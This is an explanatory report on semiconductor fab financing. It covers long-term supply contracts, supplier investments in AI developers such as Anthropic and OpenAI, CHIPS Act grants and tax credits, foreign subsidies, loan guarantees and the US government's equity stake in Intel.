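In return, the customer controls a share of the output. It usually has no say over where the chipmaker builds or how it runs the factory, but it can count on wafers that a competitor might otherwise have bought. It also takes on risk, because a chip designer that commits to buying five years of wafers has to predict its sales as accurately as the foundry would otherwise have had to.

These contracts became common during the chip shortage of 2021. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes older generations of chips, told investors that year that it had long-term agreements worth more than $19.5 billion, with about $2.5 billion in advance payments and reservation fees. When demand weakened in 2023, the company collected payments from some customers for wafers they did not take and renegotiated volumes with others. Suppliers have reason to renegotiate because they want future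 orders from the customer as well as the money they are owed.

The value of the promise also depends on whether the customer can pay. This matters a great deal in AI, because if people spent less on AI than expected, a young AI company might need fewer chips and run out of money at the same time. A commitment from Google or Microsoft, which have other large businesses, would protect the chipmaker much better than an equally large one from a company that depends on raising new capital every year.

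### Long-term contracts for memory

One maker's standard memory chips can usually replace another's, so prices move sharply with supply and demand. A contract that fixes only the volume keeps the production lines busy but does not protect the maker if the price collapses. A fixed price protects the maker in a glut and the buyer in a shortage, but whichever side would do better at the market price will want to renegotiate. The contract can also set a minimum and a maximum price and let the price follow the market in between.

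HBM makers have usually agreed prices and volumes about a year ahead. Micron said in December 2025 that it had done so for all the HBM it would make in 2026. In March 2026 it announced its first five-year agreement with a customer. Micron said this agreement contained more specific commitments than its earlier long-term agreements, which had typically run for a year.

Five-year contracts are a big improvement, but they are still short compared with the time it takes to build a new fab. A contract that started in early 2026 would end in early 2031. Micron's first New York fab is due to open in the third quarter of 2030, so the contract would cover only its first few months. Agreements of this length mostly protect fabs that are already running or nearly finished. A chipmaker planning a new fab has to trust that customers will renew.

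Some announced deals commit the customer to even less. In October 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply OpenAI's data-centre programme, which OpenAI projected would need up to 900,000 memory wafers a month. A letter of intent generally does not oblige the customer to buy, so a memory maker that built fabs for that volume would bear nearly all the risk of demand falling short.

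If AI demand falls, memory makers can move wafer capacity from HBM back to standard memory. This would help the first company to switch. But HBM uses so much wafer capacity per bit that if all three makers switched at once, they would add a great deal of standard memory to the market and drive down its price. A long-term HBM contract therefore also gives some protection to a maker's other products.

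### Selling part of a fab

A chipmaker can put a fab into a separate company and sell part of that company to an investment fund, as Intel did twice. In August 2022 Intel announced that Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, would fund 49% of an expansion in Arizona costing up to $30 billion. In June 2024 Apollo, an American investment firm, agreed to pay $11 billion for 49% of a venture linked to Intel's Fab 34 in Ireland. Intel kept 51% of each venture and continued to operate the fabs.

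Although the investor has a 49% stake, Intel kept much more than 51% of the demand risk. Under the agreements, Intel has the right to buy all of the output and must keep production above minimum levels or pay penalties. The investor's income therefore depends largely on Intel honouring its contracts, much as a lender's would. The funds did not get to choose the fabs' customers or products.

This kind of money can be expensive. In April 2026 Intel agreed to buy back Apollo's stake for $14.2 billion, which would give it full ownership of the fab again. The price was 29% more than Apollo had paid less than two years earlier, not counting any profits the venture had paid Apollo in the meantime. The original deal had given Intel cash when its finances were weak, without requiring it to issue new shares, and Intel agreed to the buyback once it could afford it.

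TSMC has little need for such partners at the leading edge. In May TSMC (2026) approved up to $20 billion of new capital for its Arizona subsidiary, which it owns outright. It has been more willing to share ownership of specialised factories. In August TSMC (2026) approved an investment of up to 282 billion yen in a joint venture with Sony's chip business to develop and make image sensors. Unlike an investment fund, Sony brings demand as well as money, because it sells these sensors.

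A company can also control a factory without owning any of it. In its talks about Elon Musk's planned Terafab, TSMC left open who would own the plant but insisted on running it.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Chipmakers have also begun to invest in the companies that use their chips. *台積電董事會決議 Q3 配息調升至 9 元新高* (林, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 TSMC's board approved up to $500 million for shares in Anthropic and the same amount for shares in OpenAI. The board set aside another $500 million to create an investment company for the chip industry.

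TSMC completed the Anthropic purchase just over a week later. It bought about six million shares at $83 each, Anthropic's initial public offering price, according to 钛媒体's *台积电子公司斥资5亿美元认购Anthropic股票*. The purchase gave TSMC about 0.03% of Anthropic, according to webindia123's *TSMC invests USD 500 million in Anthropic, acquires 0.03% stake* (2026).

Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron also took part in the same private sale. TSMC invested the least of the seven, according to Newtalk新聞's *台積電壓線入股Anthropic和OpenAI 同步成立投資子公司* (2026). Anthropic was seeking $26 billion from the whole sale, according to RYT9's *TSMC ทุ่ม 1 พันล้านดอลล์ลงทุน Anthropic-OpenAI* (2026). All seven investors supply some part of the compute that AI developers use. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* that Anthropic's IPO filing described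 its dependence on a small group of chip and memory suppliers.

Suppliers may be funding demand for their own products. Suppose a chip designer invests $1 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on renting compute. The cloud company buys more accelerators to meet the order, and part of the money returns to the chip designer as sales. TSMC receives more orders for wafers and plans another fab. None of this money has come from people who use AI. If users never spend enough, the investors' shares will lose their value at the same time as the orders disappear.

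Around 2000, Lucent and competing telecommunications equipment makers similarly lent money to young network companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. When many of those companies failed, the equipment makers lost the loans and the customers.

Some recent deals link investment to purchases. In November 2025 Nvidia committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to Caproasia's *United States $350 Billion AI Research Startup Anthropic* (2025). In the same announcement, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that would run on Nvidia's chips. An analyst at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute told Newtalk新聞 that TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies need Anthropic and OpenAI to raise at least two years of operating funds, so that the two can finish their data centres and pay for the compute.

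TSMC's two investments total at most $1 billion, which is tiny compared with its sales of $86.9 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI could spend the whole sum on TSMC's wafers, it would account for only about 1% of those sales. One industry veteran told Newtalk新聞 that $1 billion was not a great burden for a company likely to earn almost $90 billion in profit this year.

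This argument is convincing for TSMC alone but less convincing for the suppliers as a group. The $26 billion Anthropic sought would pay for less than two years of its contract with SpaceX at the maximum rate, and SpaceX is only one of its compute suppliers. That is far too little to finance AI demand in general, but enough to affect how much one developer can order.

Investors with nothing to sell to Anthropic have also put in money. Six investment firms led its funding round in May 2026, including Capital Group and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC (2026). In November the suppliers paid the same price as the public, which was above the original range of $70 to $78, so there is no sign that Anthropic needed its suppliers to support the sale. Still, a high share price reflects what investors expect AI to earn, and does not show that users will spend enough to fill fabs that open in 2029.

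TSMC also tries to check demand itself. According to 박, worries about how AI companies would finance their data centres had contributed to a sharp fall in Asian chip shares by October. TSMC replied that it had reviewed the cloud companies' spending, finances and power supply, and had sent teams to inspect US data centres. It still found more demand than it could meet and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

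These inspections work well against customers who order more than they can install, but less well against demand that depends on suppliers' money, because a data centre looks the same whether AI users or a chip company paid for it. To tell the difference, TSMC would need to know how much the AI developers earn from their users and how much of their compute bill that covers.

The investments may help a little with this. The industry veteran thought they would give TSMC a clearer view of the market for AI services, which it normally learns about only through its customers. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said they were meant to strengthen the AI ecosystem that TSMC is part of. TSMC is also using its N3 process to make the first version of Jalapeno, a chip OpenAI developed with Broadcom, so OpenAI is becoming close to a direct customer.

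A 0.03% stake gives TSMC no meaningful control over Anthropic and adds very little to what TSMC would lose if the AI developers failed. Most of that loss would come from the fabs TSMC is building to supply them.

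## What governments pay towards chip factories and in what form

Many governments want chip factories (fabs) within their borders. They can give a fab's owner money, cut its taxes, lend to it, guarantee its loans or make imported chips more expensive. Each of these makes building a fab more attractive, but they differ in when the public pays and how much it can lose.

### Grants, credits, loans, guarantees and tariffs

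A grant is money that a company keeps if it meets the conditions. An investment tax credit cuts the company's tax bill by a set percentage of what it spends on a qualifying factory. A direct loan comes from the government, often at a lower interest rate than a bank would charge. With a loan guarantee, a private lender supplies the money and the government promises to repay it if the company cannot. A protective tariff is a tax on imports that lets domestic producers charge more.

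| Instrument | When the public pays | What the company must do first | Who loses if the fab fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Usually in stages during the project | Win an award and reach agreed milestones | The owner, and taxpayers for any grant the government cannot recover |
| Investment tax credit | Mostly once the building or equipment is in use | Spend money on qualifying property | The owner, and taxpayers for most of the credit |
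| Direct loan | When the government lends | Pass a credit review and accept the loan terms | The owner, then taxpayers for the unpaid debt |
| Loan guarantee | Only if the borrower defaults | Find a lender and pass a credit review | The owner, then taxpayers up to the guaranteed amount |
| Protective tariff | Whenever buyers pay more for chips | Make chips to sell in the protected market | The owner; buyers do not get the extra money back |

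A credit would lower the break-even point of the $28 billion fab, which was 78% utilisation, much more than a guarantee would. A 35% credit on the whole cost would leave the owner with $18.2 billion to recover, and the fab would break even at 51%. If the owner instead borrowed half the cost and a guarantee lowered the interest rate from 6% to 5%, the owner would save $140 million a year, but the break-even point would fall only from 89% to about 88%. A guarantee is much more valuable to a company that could not borrow at all without one.

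### Grants and loans under the CHIPS Act

The main American programme dates from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, in which Congress appropriated $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for chip research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025) gives a figure of $280 billion, but most of that was for general scientific research, which Congress had authorised without providing the money.

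By January 2025 the Department of Commerce had awarded up to $30.7 billion in grants to 19 companies for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service. About 59% was for leading-edge processors and 20% for leading-edge memory. Two of the companies also received loans, $5 billion for TSMC and $500 million for SK Hynix. TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung received 84% of the combined grants and loans.

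The programme has grown only slightly since then. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 49 projects at 24 companies by July 2026, with about $31.7 billion in grants. None of the nine newest projects, listed in GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), will make AI processors. Most are for metals, magnets and other materials, while Bosch and Powerex will make or package chips that control electrical power.

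These figures are for awards, which Commerce pays out in stages. By April 2026 it had paid $13.1 billion, about 42% of the total. Each project has milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. The company can miss a milestone's expected date without penalty, but it loses the payment if it misses the later due date. If it has not finished the whole project by the clawback date, Commerce can demand back what it has already paid.

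By April 2026 every company had met its due dates, although some were behind their expected schedules. The U.S. Department of Commerce also set commercial milestones for TSMC's award, so construction alone does not earn the full grant. Intel no longer has to meet its remaining milestones, because in August 2025 the government exchanged its grants for shares in the company. Staged payments protect taxpayers well if a company abandons a half-built fab, but less so if the fab opens on time and later loses its customers.

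The government can also cancel an award before paying it. The Commerce Department cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion, most of the $11 billion that Congress had provided for research. By July 2026, however, the Congressional Research Service had found no public case of a factory grant being cancelled or reduced.

Grants cover a fairly small part of most projects. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) found that awards ranged from 4.6% to 38.8% of expected capital expenditure, with a median of 14.2%. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that 4% or less seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron have got below that level by announcing more investment while keeping their full awards. TSMC did so in March, before Lutnick spoke. Its $6.6 billion grant was 10% of the $65 billion it originally planned to spend in Arizona, but is 2.5% of its current $265 billion plan. Taxpayers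 are still paying the same amount for the original three fabs, so whether they got a better deal depends on why TSMC expanded its plans.

### A tax credit with no spending limit

The CHIPS Act also created an investment tax credit for factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. The credit was originally 25% of qualifying spending, but in 2025 Congress raised it to 35% for property that enters use after that year.

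A company claims the credit from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, after spending its own money. It does not have to compete for the credit or persuade Commerce that its project is important. Under the IRS's *Elective Payment of Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* (2024), it can treat the credit as tax it has already paid. A company that owes no tax, such as a chipmaker that is losing money, can therefore receive the credit in cash.

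The law doesn't cap the total cost of the credit, which could far exceed that of the grants. EY's *A closer look at how to account for government assistance* (2023) quoted an early estimate of $24 billion. Micron's first two New York fabs alone could now receive about $16 billion, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Trump’s Big Bill Boosts Micron’s Tax Break for Chip Plants*.

Companies have announced more than $825 billion of chip investment in the United States since 2022, according to a Korean article on the campaign to extend the credit (박지은, 2026). If they completed a quarter of it in time and all the spending qualified, the credit would cost about $72 billion, nearly twice the $39 billion fund for factories.

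The credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, and Congress had not extended it as of late November. On 19 November, Republican senator John Cornyn and Democratic senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to extend it for five years, and the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee. The committee's Republican and Democratic leaders had already endorsed an extension in August. In their statement, *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, they credited the policy with encouraging significant investment, including in their states of Idaho and Oregon.

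Chip companies want the semiconductor credit broadened as well as extended. Leddy reports in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* that the trade group SEMI has asked Congress to expand the credit to cover materials and some design work. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants the credit to last until 2032. He argues that a dependable credit is more useful than a high rate for a short time, because choosing a site, getting permits and building a fab take so long.

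*CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the credit a data-centre subsidy and urges Congress to let it expire at the deadline. Data centres cannot claim the credit, so they benefit only if cheaper fabs lead to cheaper or more plentiful chips. Letting the credit expire would reduce government spending slowly, because fabs that begin construction before the deadline can still claim it when they open years later.

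TSMC's planned Texas fab may miss the deadline for the credit, which would be worth $7.9 billion if all $22.6 billion of spending qualified. Construction is due to start only in 2027. Under Treasury rules, a company can also count as having begun construction once it has spent 5% of the cost, which for the Texas fab would mean spending about $1.1 billion before the end of December. Without that spending or an extension, TSMC would have to start building early or forgo the credit.

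### What a $20 billion fab receives

Suppose a company builds a $20 billion fab in the United States, starts construction in time for the credit and spends the whole amount on qualifying property. The credit would be worth 35% of that, or $7 billion. A grant at Lutnick's preferred level of 4% would add $0.8 billion. A grant of 12.8%, which was Samsung's share of its expected investment in Texas, would add about $2.6 billion.

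The company can receive both the grant and the credit in full, because the IRS's *Federal Income Tax Treatment of Certain Amounts Paid or Incurred* (2024) confirms that spending under a CHIPS award can still count towards the credit. If the company had to subtract the 13% grant from its costs first, the credit would fall to 35% of $17.4 billion, about $6.1 billion.

The company must pay tax on the grant, normally at the federal rate of 21%. The tax credit is not taxable income, but the company must subtract it from the cost it deducts from later profits. A $7 billion credit therefore adds about $1.5 billion to its later taxes.

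| | With a 4% grant | With a 13% grant |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Grant | $0.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Total before tax | $7.8 billion (39%) | $9.6 billion (48%) |
| Tax on the grant | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Tax from lost deductions | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Value after tax | $6.2 billion (31%) | $7.6 billion (38%) |

The after-tax figures are for a company that makes enough profit to owe the tax, and they leave out state taxes. The Tax Adviser's *Announcement 2024-40* warns that a company may owe tax on a grant soon after receiving it but deduct the building's cost over as long as 39 years. The 2025 tax law shortened this delay by letting companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, and of many new factory buildings, once they are in use. A company that receives part of its grant during construction may still have to pay tax on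 it before it can take those deductions.

The owner also has to raise most of the $20 billion before the credit arrives. The owner can claim some of the credit during a long construction project, but only after spending the money. A bank may lend against the expected payment.

The higher credit has largely replaced the bigger grants. A company with the old 25% credit and a 13% grant received 38% of its costs before tax. With a 35% credit and a 4% grant, it receives 39%. The smaller grants Lutnick prefers would therefore save taxpayers nothing in this example. They would also leave Commerce with less influence over each project, because the IRS has to pay any company that qualifies for the credit.

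The proportions are similar for Micron's plans in New York, where its first two fabs would cost about $48 billion. Besides the $16 billion federal credit, Micron has been promised $4.6 billion in federal grants and $2.2 billion in state tax credits. Together these would cover almost half the cost before tax.

### What other governments offer

The main foreign schemes vary so much in form that their headline totals are hard to compare. The table gives official rates and amounts announced by spring 2026.

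| Government | Main support | Rate or amount | Main recipients | Type of chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tax credits | 25% of research spending, 5% of advanced equipment | Large firms such as TSMC | Mostly leading-edge processors |
| South Korea | Investment tax credit and loans | 20% credit for large companies | Samsung and SK Hynix | Memory, including HBM, and processors |
| Japan | Research funding and grants | 2.35 trillion yen (about $15 billion) for Rapidus | Rapidus | 2-nanometre processors |
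| European Union | Grants from member states | €5 billion for the largest project | ESMC in Dresden | Older generations for cars and industry |
| China | Shares bought by a state fund | 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) | Chipmakers and their suppliers | Many types |

Taiwan's tax credit for chip equipment is small, considering how important chips are to its economy. Under its Statute for Industrial Innovation, a company has to spend heavily on research to qualify, and its total credits cannot exceed half of its income tax for the year. If equipment made up 60% of the cost of a $20 billion fab, Taiwan's credit on it would be at most $0.6 billion. South Korea's 20% credit would be worth $2.4 billion, and the American credit would be worth $4.2 billion on the equipment alone. The American credit also covers the building.

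South Korea raised its investment tax credit for large chip companies from 15% to 20% in 2025. It also enlarged a package of loans, infrastructure and other support for the chip industry to 33 trillion won, about $23 billion. A separate fund for strategic industries is due to provide 150 trillion won over five years, with about 21 trillion for chips. Half the fund's money comes from government-guaranteed bonds, and the rest comes from private investors and banks. Much of the fund's support consists of loans and investments, so the total is not the cost to taxpayers.

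Japan is taking a large risk on one company, Rapidus, which was founded in 2022 and is trying to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido though it has never run a commercial fab. In April 2026 Japan's economy ministry approved another 631.5 billion yen for Rapidus, bringing approved research support to about 2.35 trillion yen. The government has also bought shares in the company and plans to guarantee bank loans to it. Rapidus expects to need more than 7 trillion yen by early 2032, so it still has to raise a lot of private money.

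Much of Japan's support for Rapidus pays for developing the process and running a pilot line before the company has large orders. If Rapidus fails, the government will already have spent that money. Japan has also promised TSMC up to 1.2 trillion yen in grants for its two fabs in Kumamoto, which are less risky because TSMC has customers and experience. SEMI also cites a Japanese tax incentive that can cut a company's corporate income tax bill by up to 20%, which is usually worth much less than 20% of the cost of a fab.

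The European Union's Chips Act, in force since 2023, aims to bring in €43 billion of public and private investment. Most of the public money for factories comes from national governments, and the European Commission decides whether each grant is lawful. Germany's €5 billion grant to ESMC, a joint venture led by TSMC, covers about half the cost of its Dresden fab. The fab will make chips from the 28- to 12-nanometre generations, which are important to carmakers but too old for today's AI accelerators.

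Germany planned to give Intel almost €10 billion for leading-edge fabs in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in 2025 before receiving any of the grant. Europe lost its largest planned source of advanced processors as a result.

China's third national chip fund, founded in 2024, invests by buying shares. The finance ministry is its largest shareholder, and big state banks supplied about a third of its capital. The fund can invest in equipment and materials as well as fabs. It loses its investment if a company fails but, unlike a grant-giver, can sell its shares at a profit if the company succeeds. China also exempts some fabs from corporate income tax for ten years if they use 28-nanometre or more advanced processes.

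Gelsinger points out that China's third fund, at $47.5 billion, is larger than the $39 billion the CHIPS Act provided for factories, but this is a poor measure of which government spends more. China's figure is capital to be invested over many years, and it leaves out the two earlier funds, local subsidies and tax breaks. The American figure leaves out the tax credit, which could add $16 billion for Micron's two fabs alone.

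### The US-Taiwan agreement

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan reached a trade agreement under which Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan's government is also to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment by Taiwanese companies in the United States.

The companies expect to own what they build with the first sum, and American officials counted towards it $100 billion that TSMC had promised in 2025. With the further $100 billion announced in July 2026, TSMC alone has announced $200 billion. The second sum is for loans that banks may make, and Taiwan's government pays only if borrowers default. The two sums therefore shouldn't be added together as a $500 billion payment.

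The guarantees are still a large commitment for Taiwan, since they could cover loans equal to about two and a half times its central government's annual budget. TSMC hardly needs them, but they could help the smaller suppliers that would have to follow it to Arizona. The arrangement is unusual because Taiwanese taxpayers would bear the risk for factories in the United States.

The agreement also lets companies that build American fabs import some chips without paying the US tariff on semiconductors. While a fab is under construction, its owner can import chips equivalent to up to 2.5 times the planned capacity. After completion, the limit falls to 1.5 times. For a fab designed to process 600,000 wafers a year, the limit would be 1.5 million wafers during construction and 900,000 afterwards. TSMC can therefore avoid tariffs on some of its Taiwanese chips by building in Arizona.

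President Trump favours tariffs over grants, and in March 2025 he urged Congress to abolish the CHIPS Act. Tariffs take no money from the budget, but chip buyers pay for them through higher prices. When Trump imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026, he exempted those for American data centres. The exemption kept costs down for AI companies but left American fabs with little protection in their fastest-growing market.

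Gelsinger argues that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States, while the credit makes the investment affordable, so one cannot replace the other. His argument is reasonable for a company that has trouble raising money, because a tariff brings in no revenue for a fab until the fab has chips to sell, and by then a later president may have removed the tariff. TSMC needs less help with financing, so the threat of a tariff could influence its plans without a subsidy.

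### OpenAI and the cost of a guarantee

Loan guarantees became controversial in the United States in November 2025, when OpenAI was planning to spend more than $1 trillion on computing over several years. On 5 November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a government "backstop" could make the necessary borrowing cheaper. Later that day she withdrew the word and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

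Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 6 November that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He added that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip fabs but had not formally applied for any. Altman saw guarantees for fabs as different because an independent chip supply would help all American companies, while a data centre would mainly benefit its owner.

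OpenAI had already asked the White House science office for another kind of public support. In a letter on 27 October, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed extending the 35% tax credit to AI data centres, servers and electrical equipment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). He also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers that supply the industry.

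A guarantee seems cheap because the government does not pay anything when it makes the promise. Its expected cost, leaving out fees and interest, is

expected cost = loan × chance of default × share of the loan lost

Suppose the government guarantees a $14 billion loan for half the cost of the $28 billion fab. If the chance of default is 10% and selling the fab would recover 40% of the debt, the expected cost is $14 billion × 0.10 × 0.60, or $840 million. The government will probably pay nothing, but it has a one-in-ten chance of paying $8.4 billion.

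Since the early 1990s, American budget law has required federal agencies to set aside the expected cost of a loan or guarantee when they commit to it, so that the cost is visible. The CHIPS Act allowed up to $6 billion for this purpose, to support as much as $75 billion of lending, or 8 cents for each dollar of loans. If losses exceed the amount set aside, the Treasury pays the difference without a new vote in Congress.

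The estimate can be badly wrong if many borrowers depend on the same market. Suppose the government guaranteed ten of these loans to unrelated businesses. It would expect about one default, and ten at once would be almost impossible. But if all ten borrowers were chipmakers relying on AI demand, one slump could cause them all to default and cost the government $84 billion. The expected cost is $8.4 billion in both cases. The fabs would also be hard to sell in a slump, so the government might recover much less than 40%.

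In 2009 the US Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan for a factory where Solyndra would make solar panels. Panel prices fell sharply, Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers lost almost the whole amount. Other borrowers in the department's loan programmes repaid their debts, so this one failure does not show that guarantees are a bad policy. But chipmakers face a similar risk, because a glut can lower chip prices just as their loans come due.

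A full guarantee also gives the lender little reason to check whether the fab will have enough customers. The government can instead guarantee only part of the loan, so that the lender shares any loss. It can also charge the borrower a fee for the risk. Both measures make the loan more expensive and so reduce the benefit to the company.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is right that more companies can benefit from a fab than from OpenAI's own data centres. The two differ less in their risk to taxpayers, because a fab built for AI chips would lose its orders if data-centre owners stopped buying. The tax credit OpenAI requested could also cost more than the guarantees Altman rejected. On a $20 billion data centre, a 35% credit would cost $7 billion even if the project succeeded. A guarantee on $10 billion of borrowing would be expected to cost $600 million at the rates in the example,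 though a default would cost $6 billion. The Cornyn-Kelly bill would extend the credit's deadline for chip factories, and Congress has not opened the credit to data centres.

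## State ownership and the conditions attached to public money

The US tax credit for chip factories leaves almost every decision to the company. The main restriction is that a company has to repay the credit if it substantially expands chipmaking in China within ten years. Grants under the CHIPS Act came with many more conditions. In August 2025 the government took shares in Intel in return for grants it had already promised. This left it with less formal say over Intel's factories than it had under the grant agreement.

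### What the original grants required

The Commerce Department signed a separate agreement with each company, but most of the large awards had similar conditions. The table's last column shows which conditions still apply to Intel.

| Condition | Problem it addressed | Intel since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment on milestones | Paying for a fab that the company never finishes | Dropped, except for military chips |
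| Profit sharing | Overpaying for a project that turns out to be very profitable | Dropped |
| Limits on buybacks and dividends | Grants going straight to shareholders | Still apply to the award money |
| Limits on expansion in China | Subsidised companies adding to Chinese capacity | Still apply |
| Limits on joint research and licensing | Technology reaching companies tied to rival governments | Still apply |
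| Workforce rules | Labour shortages and poor working conditions | Dropped, except where the law requires them |

The 2023 rules required profit sharing on grants above $150 million. Applicants have a reason to make their projects look unprofitable, because a low forecast supports a bigger award. Under the rules, a project that earned much more cash than forecast would owe the government part of the excess, up to 75% of the grant. For Intel's $7.9 billion award, the maximum would have been about $5.9 billion.

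The buyback limit is weaker than it sounds. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, which usually benefits the remaining shareholders. The law forbids using CHIPS money for this, but Pollard and Brown (2026), in *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise*, point out that companies can still use other money. Suppose a company has set aside $1 billion for a fab and then receives a $1 billion grant. It can legally spend the grant on the fab and its own $1 billion on buybacks.

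The Commerce Department invited applicants to promise to forgo all stock buybacks for five years. GlobalFoundries made no such promise, according to Pollard and Brown, and in 2026 it announced $500 million of buybacks after winning up to $1.5 billion in CHIPS funding. It had reached its first two milestones by then, so taxpayers were getting the construction they had paid for. But the buybacks make it unclear whether the company needed the whole grant.

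The China limit is stricter because it covers a company's whole business, regardless of where the money comes from. For ten years, the company can add very little advanced capacity in China, and the Commerce Department can demand the award back if the company adds more.

The workforce rules drew the most criticism. *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies*, a paper from ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the grants, blames them for part of the delay in signing contracts. For example, Commerce asked companies how they would provide child care and encouraged them to finance affordable housing. Housing vouchers are harder to justify, but child care has some connection to output, because a fab that cannot find enough workers opens late, as TSMC's first one in Arizona did.

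### How Intel's grants became shares

Intel won its factory grant, the largest awarded, in November 2024. The Defense Department had also promised it about $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. By August 2025 Intel had received only $2.2 billion of the factory grant, although it certified that month that it had spent at least $7.9 billion on the projects. Because the government paid the grant in stages, Intel was still waiting for money from a new administration that disliked the grant programme.

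On 7 August President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House on 11 August, and the Commerce Department soon pressed Intel to exchange the unpaid grants for shares. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes the talks using documents from a shareholder lawsuit, which WIRED first reported. A Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. The board's minutes record that the financial terms were not attractive to Intel. Two days later the directors approved the deal.

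The terms are in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a filing for investors. The government would pay the remaining $5.7 billion of the factory grant as soon as it could, and the $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave under that programme's own conditions. Intel would issue 433.3 million new shares, a stake of about 9.9%. The average price was

$8.87 billion / 433.3 million shares = $20.47 a share

Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, according to *Trump's Intel deal has already given the government a $1.9 billion gain* (Price and Liedtke, 2025). The stake was therefore worth $10.7 billion, more than Intel was due to receive for it. Intel put 158.7 million of the shares into escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrive.

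The government received no board seat and no right to inside information. Its shares are ordinary shares, although Price and Liedtke call them non-voting. Commerce agreed to vote them with Intel's board, except on proposals that would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. Trump wrote that the United States "fully owns and controls" 10% of Intel, but under these terms it has little control over the stake it owns.

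According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the day the deal closed, Commerce released Intel from its project milestones, profit sharing and most other restrictions. It also agreed to remove the claw-back terms on the $2.2 billion it had already paid. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the administration was giving Intel billions "with no meaningful strings attached" (The Next Web, *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*). That is a little unfair, since the China limits remain and Commerce may be able to demand repayment if Intel breaks them. But Warren is right about the factories, because Intel no longer has to finish any particular fab by a particular date to keep the money.

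### What the stake is worth

Intel's shares were trading at $59.68 on 2 December 2026, according to *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High* (Moadel, 2026). At that price, the 433.3 million shares, including any still in escrow, are worth about $25.9 billion. The April value in the table comes from The Next Web, and the June and November values come from *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026).

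| Date | Share price | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | $24.80 | $10.7 billion |
| April 2026 | about $83 | about $36 billion |
| 22 June 2026 | $140.94 | about $61 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | about $24 billion |
| 2 December 2026 | $59.68 | about $25.9 billion |

The government's gain on its $25.9 billion Intel stake depends on what it paid. The gain is $17 billion if the price was $8.9 billion, or $14.8 billion if the earlier $2.2 billion counts too. Trump said the government had paid nothing, because it had already promised the grants, which would make the whole $25.9 billion a gain. Trump's method is best for judging the exchange itself, because Intel might well have received most of the money anyway. But that calculation should also subtract the value of the conditions the government gave up.

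A gain on the shares is poor evidence that the deal added any chipmaking capacity. The stake lost $37 billion in value between June and November, although Intel had not lost factories worth that much. Phillips reports that Arm and Marvell, two chip designers that own no fabs, also reached record prices in June and had fallen 60% and 55% by November. Investors seem to have been changing their minds about AI and the chip industry in general.

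The deal is also too recent for any fab it prompted Intel to build to be in full production. Intel began high-volume production with its newest process, 18A, in January 2026, but in an Arizona fab that it had started building in 2021. Its two Ohio fabs have been delayed until 2030 or 2031, according to The Next Web.

Intel's data-centre sales rose 78% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which helps to explain why investors value the company more highly than in 2025. Demand can raise a chipmaker's share price long before the company can make more chips. Moadel reports that Intel expects its stock of server chips to be nearly gone by the first quarter of 2027, with new capacity arriving only late that year.

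The deal gave Intel some of the government's promised money earlier, but no extra money for construction. However, a company with a high share price can raise money for fabs by selling new shares. In August 2026 Intel sold 242 million new shares at $95 each, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026), raising $23 billion before fees. Tom's Hardware's *Intel raises $19.7 billion to help fund future projects* cites a report that investors wanted $100 billion worth. The article's $19.7 billion figure is lower than Intel's apparently because it leaves out fees and the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

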